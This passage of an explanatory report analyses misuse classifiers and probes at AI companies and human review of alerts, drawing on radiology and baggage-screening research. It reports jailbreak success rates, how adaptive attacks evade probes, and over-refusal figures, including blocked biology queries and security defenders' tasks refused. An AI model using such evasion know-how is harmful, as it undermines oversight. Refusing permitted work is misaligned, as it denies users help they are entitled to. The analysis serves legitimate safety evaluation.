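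In Anthropic's system, the probe keeps a running average of its scores so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from a small Claude model also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Including the probe's score helps because the two make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the language model's than two language models' scores agreed with each other.

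According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first stage of the company's misuse detection checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a language model then judges whether the content is dangerous. (A system card is the document a company publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards.) A first stage like this will escalate a lot of biology homework, so its flag rate mostly reflects how often people discuss these subjects.

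### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic ran its screen on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Out of every 10 million exchanges, about 550,000 were escalated and 5,000 were marked for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

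In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which is a flag rate. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. But the paper doesn't report precision, which depends on how many of the refusals were mistakes. The next table shows three possibilities consistent with 5,000 refusals in 10 million exchanges.

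| Real misuse among the 5,000 refusals | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1% | 0.0495% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.045% |
| 4,500 | 90% | 0.005% |

Anthropic could have experts read 200 randomly chosen refusals. If the experts agreed on what counts as misuse, they could estimate precision, the share of refusals that were responses to actual misuse, to within about seven percentage points. The sample would not measure recall, the share of misuse that the model refused.

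Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original system, which it introduced in February 2025. That comparison is weak because the older figure, 0.38%, was a difference of only 19 refusals between Claude with and without the classifiers in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted at the time that the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports a production refusal rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design, which makes the drop about 32%. Two intermediate designs had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system refuses slightly more than either of them. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs about a thirtieth of the computing that the older design did.

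### One weakness in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack its screens. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards, and the company worries most about *universal* ones, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. The 2025 system cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a week-long public demonstration, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, and one found a universal jailbreak.

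Red-teamers testing the newer systems had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a serious weakness when a single method got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts, assuming that weaknesses turn up independently.

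| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| January 2026 system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The January 2026 system has the lowest rate, but a single weakness is very little evidence. Even if the system were as weak as the older design, red-teamers would find one weakness or none in about 15% of such trials. Its true rate could be anywhere from less than a hundredth of the older design's rate to almost twice that rate. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

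Even that comparison is fair only if the attempts were alike. The systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and how it paid red-teamers. One persistent person can also account for thousands of attempts. The number of jailbreaks found depends on who is looking as well as on the screen. For the two-stage system without a probe, the paid red-teamers found no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

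The figure of one weakness in 198,000 attempts is closer to a measure of how much work it takes to break the screen. It is not a recall of 99.9995%, because a weakness here is a method that can be reused once someone finds it. Most of the other attempts were presumably steps in a search, or got partial answers that didn't reach Anthropic's bar. As a measure of work, the result is respectable. The red-teamers put in roughly 1,700 hours, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

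### Google DeepMind's weighted error

Google DeepMind's study has good data on misses but little on live traffic, the opposite of Anthropic's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five dangerous. Such requests are hard to recognise because people who defend systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

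To compare probes by one number, they took a weighted average of the error rates on the nine sets. Each error rate on ordinary prompts got a weight of 50, each one on attacks 5, and each one on hard negatives (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but considered an occasional false alarm on a hard negative acceptable.

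Weighting errors by how much they matter is sensible, and much better than using accuracy. But a weighted error isn't a percentage of cases, so it is easy to misread. The probe selected for further study had a weighted error of 2.64%, which a reader could take to mean that it was right about 97% of the time. It missed 8.58% of plain attacks, 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42.46% of *adaptive* attacks, which another model had rewritten to get past the screen. It missed only 2.41% of attacks that used jailbreaks already in circulation, so a company that tested only on those would have thought the probe far more robust than it was.

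In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes that scored best under the lower weight missed too many attacks. They published both sets of results, and the table shows the same probe design under each weight.

| | Weight of 5 for missed attacks | Weight of 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
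| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Adaptive attacks missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The second version has the lower weighted error but misses seven in ten adaptive attacks. Its error is lower partly because misses carry less weight, so the same misses add less to the total. The rest of the improvement comes from a stricter threshold, which misses more attacks but raises fewer false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 were a plain attack and the rest were ordinary, the first version would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the second about 25. A company with few reviewers might prefer the second, but it couldn't make that choice from the weighted error alone.

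When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either alone, although the uncertainty was wide. Adaptive attacks remained a problem for the language model too, which missed 21% of them on its own. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

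### One threshold, several results

Neither study establishes how far a single threshold can be trusted once the traffic changes. Reflection AI tested this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents did computer work. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set, then kept it fixed.

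| Test | What counts as one case | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agent sessions | One passage | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| The same agent sessions | One whole session | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Single questions from a public test | One request | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | One whole session | none in the test | 0.56% |

The probe flagged harmless agent sessions ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the probe catches 94% of those, it would raise about 580 false alarms for each real case when the harmless traffic resembles the agent sessions, and about 60 when it resembles ordinary coding. A company that sells mostly to ordinary programmers should therefore expect something near the lower figure, while one whose customers test networks for a living should expect more false alarms.

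The probe's false-positive rate also varied among the agent sessions and was lowest on the synthetic ones. It flagged 2.5% of the harmless sessions that Alfano and colleagues had generated themselves, 6.9% of those from actual deployment, and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The Gray Swan group is small, and its rate is very uncertain.

The first two rows of the table come from the same sessions, yet the false-positive rate is twice as high for passages as for sessions. The passage count includes harmless passages from dangerous sessions, and the probe flagged 21% of those, compared with 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the supposed false alarms, many appeared to contain harmful content. A language model had supplied all the labels, so some of the probe's apparent errors are probably labelling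 mistakes.

A stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, cut the false alarm rate on ordinary coding sessions to 0.09%, but it also lowered the share of dangerous agent sessions caught from 94% to 80%. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about 11 false alarms for each dangerous session caught, instead of 60. The stricter threshold would be better for many companies, but the headline figure of 93.1% comes from the looser one.

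The choice of unit had an even larger effect in another test. Gray Swan's automated red-teamer had attacked Beam without the probe, and 8.27% of its attempts succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts and found that, with the probe, only 0.56% of all attempts would have succeeded without being flagged. However, the attempts had aimed at 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and for 16 of these at least one success still went unflagged. The second figure is more worrying because someone who wants a particular kind of help needs only one success. The red-teamer also got no feedback from the probe, so the test can't show how well the probe would work against someone who adapted to it.

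These units make it nearly impossible to rank the companies. Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of exchanges, while Reflection AI's 5.4% is a share of sessions, which often run to tens of thousands of words. If a screen flags one exchange in 2,000 at random, a session of 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one flag. Real flags cluster in a few conversations, so the true chance would be lower, but the hundredfold difference between the two figures is still misleading. The subjects also differ, since Anthropic's study covers weapons of mass destruction and the other two cover cyberattacks, where harmless look-alikes are far more common.

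### What the system cards add

System cards come out with each major model, so they are more current than research papers. OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra's misuse monitor on deliberately difficult conversations checked by experts. Some were borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, some came from the company's own investigators, and some were synthetic, to cover behaviour that hadn't appeared in real traffic. The set is reasonable for finding faults, but it can't be used to estimate the monitor's precision on live traffic, and recall measured on it applies only to the kinds of case it includes.

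An outside test of the same model is easier to interpret. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent requests to GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and had done the same with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows below are SecureBio's results, as OpenAI reports them, and the other rows are calculated from those results.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
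| Recall (share of dangerous requests refused) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Share of harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy if half of requests are dangerous | 82.6% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy if one in 10,000 is dangerous | 99.0% | 95.3% |
| Precision if one in 10,000 is dangerous | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The newer system catches a quarter more of the dangerous requests and refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones. It is more accurate than the older system only if more than about 18% of requests are dangerous, so on anything like real traffic the older one would score higher, even though it misses a third of dangerous requests.

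The test counts an answer as a refusal if it avoids the substance of the question, even when nothing was formally blocked, so it measures the model and its screen together. OpenAI's own tests of the model without the screen showed a similar pattern. Safe responses to the most severe biology requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

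Anthropic similarly kept a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, because the model is better at cyberattacks than earlier ones, and expects its classifiers to block some harmless uses. The company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

### Who gets refused by mistake

A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a very high rate for a small group of users. Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 refusals in the Anthropic example were mistakes, and that all 4,500 involved biologists, who accounted for one exchange in 1,000. Biologists would have had 45% of their 10,000 exchanges wrongly refused, and no one else would have been affected. The real mistakes are probably concentrated to some degree, though how much is unknown. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the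 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it preferred a crude screen to delaying the release by weeks or months. The blocked queries included users' questions about their lab results and biology courses. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%.

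That 85% is the drop in the flag rate, which could in principle come from missing more dangerous requests as well as from flagging fewer harmless ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report recall for either version. Since nearly everything had been blocked before, most of the drop was very probably in false alarms.

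Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so users could still get a response. This makes a false alarm much less harmful. A student will hardly notice the difference, but a virologist who needs the stronger model will. After the August update, Anthropic still described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

OpenAI's cybersecurity figures show how much legitimate work a general screen can stop. The company gave GPT-6 Astra a range of tasks that defenders do, such as writing a small program to prove that a security flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of those proof tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. For authorised tests that imitate an attacker, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9% respectively. Since the model was able to do the work, nearly all of the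 difference comes from the safeguards.

Whether these refusals count as false positives depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's policy is to restrict such help for unapproved users, so the refusals were correct under its own rules, though an unapproved defender would disagree. The same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. In response, Anthropic has set up a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI has set up one for biology and another for security. The burden then falls on people who are hard to verify, such as students and independent researchers.

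### After the alert

OpenAI also looks at whole accounts, because an attacker can keep trying. When an account reaches a set level of risk, automated systems review it more deeply, and sometimes a person does too. The company may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter refusals, suggest the user seek approved access, remove the most capable features, or suspend or ban the user. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI doesn't have to cut off everyone because of one person's misuse.

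Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag, though not by as much as their number suggests. A virologist may set off a biology screen every working day for the same innocent reason, and 50 such flags are hardly more informative than one. OpenAI calls action against accounts a coarse tool and acknowledges its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

The most serious response is to tell the police. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged a ChatGPT account and banned it in June 2025, about eight months before its owner carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff had discussed alerting the Canadian police, but the company decided that the account's activity didn't meet its standard for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

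The screen had produced a true positive. OpenAI had already found the account, so higher recall would have made no difference. The threshold that mattered was the second one, for calling the police. People applied it, and it was much stricter than the threshold for a ban.

The second threshold may have been too high, but that depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 people banned for violent conversations went on to attack someone, referring all of them would report 999 harmless people to the police for each attacker. Most of those people would have written something alarming, and some might have welcomed help, but others would have been visited by police over a piece of fiction. Refusing an answer does little harm by comparison, so a company can reasonably require much higher precision before it calls the police than before it blocks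 a reply. Someone still has to judge each case, usually from a few pages of conversation and with no way to check whether the person means it.

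## Does a person's final decision correct the screen's errors?

In all four settings, a person makes the final decision on at least some alerts. This is reassuring only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's and the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with the machine. Experiments have tested both conditions, mostly on people who look for tumours in X-rays or weapons in luggage.

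### What a reviewer of alerts can correct

The hypothetical screen described earlier flags 90 of the 100 dangerous cases, along with 9,999 harmless ones. Reviewers who see only these alerts can clear the false alarms, but they never see the ten dangerous cases that the screen missed. Their review can raise precision but not recall, and each dangerous case they wrongly clear lowers recall.

The next table assumes that the reviewers wrongly uphold 1% of the false alarms. The 12% and 30% error rates come from an experiment with breast radiologists, described below.

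| Real alerts wrongly cleared | Dangerous cases stopped | Recall of screen and reviewers together | Precision after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90 | 90% | 47% |
| 12% | 79 | 79% | 44% |
| 30% | 63 | 63% | 39% |

Without review, 0.9% of the cases the screen flags are dangerous, so even the worst reviewers in the table help harmless customers a great deal. They also let through 27 dangerous cases that the screen had caught.

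Some reviewers also have very little time per case. According to figures collected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and airport screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag. More time doesn't always help, though, because the reviewer may lack the necessary information. A bank analyst with the right birth date can rule out a match in seconds, but one who has only a company's name can't identify its hidden owner even in an hour.

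### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

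| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the rare tools but had pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. The experiment was small, with only 20 tools per person in the rarest condition, and later research has not supported wrong key presses as a general explanation for misses. They are even less likely to explain why a bank analyst misses a case after spending several minutes on an alert.

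The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session.

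The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the laboratory. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were clearly visible. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in normal work, 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because radiologists knew they were in an experiment in only one of them, and this may have changed their behavior. Evans and colleagues argue that the difference would, if anything, make radiologists more careful with patients they believed were real. A cleaner comparison was impossible, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

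*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) confirmed the effect in professional baggage screeners during an hour-long laboratory test. In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners who worked for up to an hour detected fewer threats as the session went on, but only when they had to inspect many images per minute. A heavy workload may therefore also cause misses.

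Some kinds of dangerous case are much rarer than others. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the gap may be because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. An analyst who has seen hundreds of misspelled names but only one forged shipping document has likewise had little chance to learn what such forgeries look like.

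All of these tasks are visual searches, and most last only seconds. Comparing a customer's records with a sanctions entry is different work, so the miss rates above may not apply to it. But real matches can be rare enough among a bank's alerts for the effect to matter. In the earlier example based on Swedish test results, they made up 0.13% of alerts.

### Early stopping and a stricter standard

Researchers have proposed two main causes. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner, or they may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. Wolfe and Van Wert argued in 2010 that both occur.

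Fleck and Mitroff's data are consistent with people stopping their search early, because people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the trials before a miss than on those before a success. But when Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast, miss rates stayed relatively high. Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the reverse case, in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2010) reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people then raised more false alarms but didn't answer "target present" any faster. A change in how much evidence people needed before reporting a target explains this result better than haste does.

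That standard works like a screen's threshold, so people can raise it without getting worse at telling the two groups apart. This may be why a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no effect on radiologists' AUROC. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's team reanalysed its data and found changes in the radiologists' confidence ratings that suggested a stricter standard.

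Requiring more evidence before flagging a bag makes sense for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. If only one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably something harmless, such as a hairdryer, so clearing the bag will usually be correct. As dangerous cases become rarer, reviewers who maximise accuracy in this way behave more like the screen that flags nothing.

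Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and mainly blame wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that stopping early is the cause in searches of moving displays. The answer matters in practice because forcing reviewers to spend longer on each alert won't help much if their attention wanders during the extra time.

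### When a rare category expands

People can also react to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

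The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also appeared in more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. In another study, people played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted before.

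A reviewer who reacted this way would uphold more false alarms as real cases became rarer, whereas the low-prevalence effect would lead the same reviewer to clear more real cases. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback largely determines which shift occurs. They showed people dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10% without warning. People became stricter about what counted as blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and looser if they got no feedback.

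Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback see that most of their errors are now false alarms, which they have many more chances to make, so they say "blue" less. In a second experiment with shapes, people who had first worked with feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped.

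Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the test to visual search, with targets in either 80% or 20% of the pictures. When targets were less common, the 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of them. The 98 who got no feedback raised more false alarms, and their miss rate didn't reliably change.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their volunteers still missed three times as many rare tools as common ones. They did tell the volunteers how common tools would be in each block, which may have had the same effect as feedback. But Levari and colleagues also warned some of their participants, and the warning had no such effect. Fingerprint examiners' work is closer to an analyst's than judging colours is. In a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, examiners became stricter with feedback and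 showed neither effect without it.

Reviewers of alerts usually get feedback on only some of their decisions. If a junior bank analyst escalates a false match, a senior colleague will probably correct the mistake, but if the analyst clears a real match, nobody may find out. Analysts who are corrected only for false alarms would probably become stricter about what they escalate. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown, so this is a guess. A content moderator who never learns the outcome of any decision might instead come to see violations where there are none.

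### When the machine gives advice

The experiments so far tested people working alone. A reviewer often sees the machine's verdict and may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*. This bias undermines the assumption that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the results as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

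| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who ignored the advice would have scored about the same in both columns if the mammograms were equally hard. The right-hand column is also the share of the machine's errors that the radiologists corrected. Inexperienced radiologists corrected one in five, and even the most experienced corrected fewer than half.

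These figures probably exaggerate the harm from a good system, because 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. At that rate, an inexperienced reader would be right about 62% of the time overall. If only 2% were wrong and readers trusted the suggestions just as much, they would be right 78% of the time. But people might put even more trust in a system that is nearly always right, and correct fewer of its rare errors.

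Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI findings and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers, but with only 30 readings per group and condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on them.

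In that study, automation bias caused false alarms. It causes misses when a machine wrongly recommends clearing a case, and misses are the greater worry if a bank uses AI to help analysts dismiss alerts.

Such advice increasingly comes from language models, which can write a persuasive paragraph as well as give a score. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave radiology residents numerical risk estimates and written interpretations, some of them wrong. It counted any answer that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias. A match doesn't prove that the resident followed the model, since some residents would have made the same mistake unaided. The aneurysm study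 avoided this problem by having the same people read the same scans without AI.

Advice can also change a reviewer's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents could revise their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A record of final decisions would not show these changes in confidence, even though a more confident resident is presumably less likely to ask a colleague.

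None of these experiments had people search thousands of cases for a handful of real ones. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to study prevalence and AI advice together, but cancer was present in half of the mammograms. It is therefore uncertain how strongly people follow AI advice when nearly every alert is false.

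### Two failures that look alike in the records

A reviewer may clear nearly every alert because most are false, or may approve whatever the machine recommends. Both are *rubber-stamping*, which is approval without a review that could change the outcome. Both produce fast decisions that rarely vary.

Suppose a bank's screen raises 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. A language model then recommends escalating 20 alerts, including eight of the real ones, and clearing the other 980. The table compares three hypothetical analysts.

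| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Agreement with the model | Real matches found | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clears every alert | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 99.0% |
| Follows every recommendation | 20 | 100% | 8 | 98.6% |
| Checks every alert | 14 | 99.2% | 9 | 99.4% |

All three analysts agree with the model at least 98% of the time. The one who clears everything finds no sanctioned customers, yet makes more correct decisions than the one who follows the model and finds eight. The three analysts' differences are easiest to see in the 20 alerts the model marked for escalation, and a single override rate for all 1,000 alerts would hide those differences. The analyst who clears everything overrules the model on all 20, the follower on none, and the careful analyst on seven.

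Analysts may clear every alert because they have learned that alerts are nearly always wrong, or follow every recommendation because they have learned that the model is nearly always right. Improving the model could therefore make the first failure less likely but the second more likely.

If there is no such model and the analyst only confirms or clears the screen's alerts, the override rate is just as hard to interpret. When 99% of alerts are false, an analyst who clears 99% of them may be doing the job perfectly, but one who clears 99.9% may be missing nine of every ten real matches.

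Banks and AI companies rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on each case, but one of the best-documented examples comes from health insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna signed off in batches on denials of claims flagged by the company's software. Internal documents showed that they had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna disputed the criticism and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

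Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the Cigna doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's decisions. The review time alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under the company's rules. The software was also looking for claims that didn't meet those rules, not for rare dangers. But Cigna's example shows that a company can have a qualified person approve every decision without anyone examining the cases.

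### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together on a rare condition comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

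Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, while doing 44% less reading. False positives did not rise significantly, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper. It reports a specificity of 98.5% for both groups, which means about 15 healthy women per 1,000 would be called back for more tests. Roughly 30% of the women called back in the AI group therefore had cancer, compared with 25% in the other group. Few of the screens described earlier are nearly that precise.

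Finding more cancers helps only if they would have become harmful. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of benefit. Cancers that appeared between screenings, the usual evidence of a miss, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The screening's recall rose by a significant 6.7 percentage points. This increase is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because recall rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would never have caused harm.

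MASAI doesn't refute the experiments on automation bias. It compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how often radiologists corrected the software's errors or accepted them. Some may well have accepted them, but if the software is good enough, people can gain more from its correct advice than they lose from its errors.

Unlike someone who reviews only alerts, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with low scores, and so had a chance to catch cancers the software had missed. A hospital can do this because it already pays people to read every image, but a bank with a million customers can't have an analyst investigate them all.

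Sorting the mammograms probably helped with the low-prevalence effect as well. A 44% reduction in reading implies that about 12% of the mammograms got a second reader. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, radiologists found cancer in nearly 5% of the mammograms with two readers and about 0.1% of the others. They therefore read most intensively where cancer was most common. But in Norway, 55% of the cancers that appeared between screenings followed a mammogram that had scored below 10. In MASAI, mammograms with such scores got only one reader, who may have expected to find nothing.

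Cancer screening is also easier to do and to evaluate than screening for sanctioned customers or malicious orders. Tumours don't adapt to the people looking for them. Doctors can confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, and many of the cancers they miss cause symptoms within a few years, so a trial can count them. A sanctioned customer who gets past both the software and the analyst has good reason to stay hidden, and the bank may record the case as another false alarm that its analyst correctly cleared.

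## What keeps human review from becoming a formality?

Airports and breast-screening programmes have tested several ways to keep reviewers alert to something they almost never see. Nearly all of the evidence again comes from people searching images, not from reviews of customer files or chatbot conversations.

### Planted cases for reviewers

Many airports use *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' real bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was planted. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few planted items, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

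Planted items are a reasonably good measure of a screener's skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that covert testers tried to carry through the checkpoint. The testers are the closest this research comes to an adversary, but they followed instructions and didn't have to adapt to the screeners.

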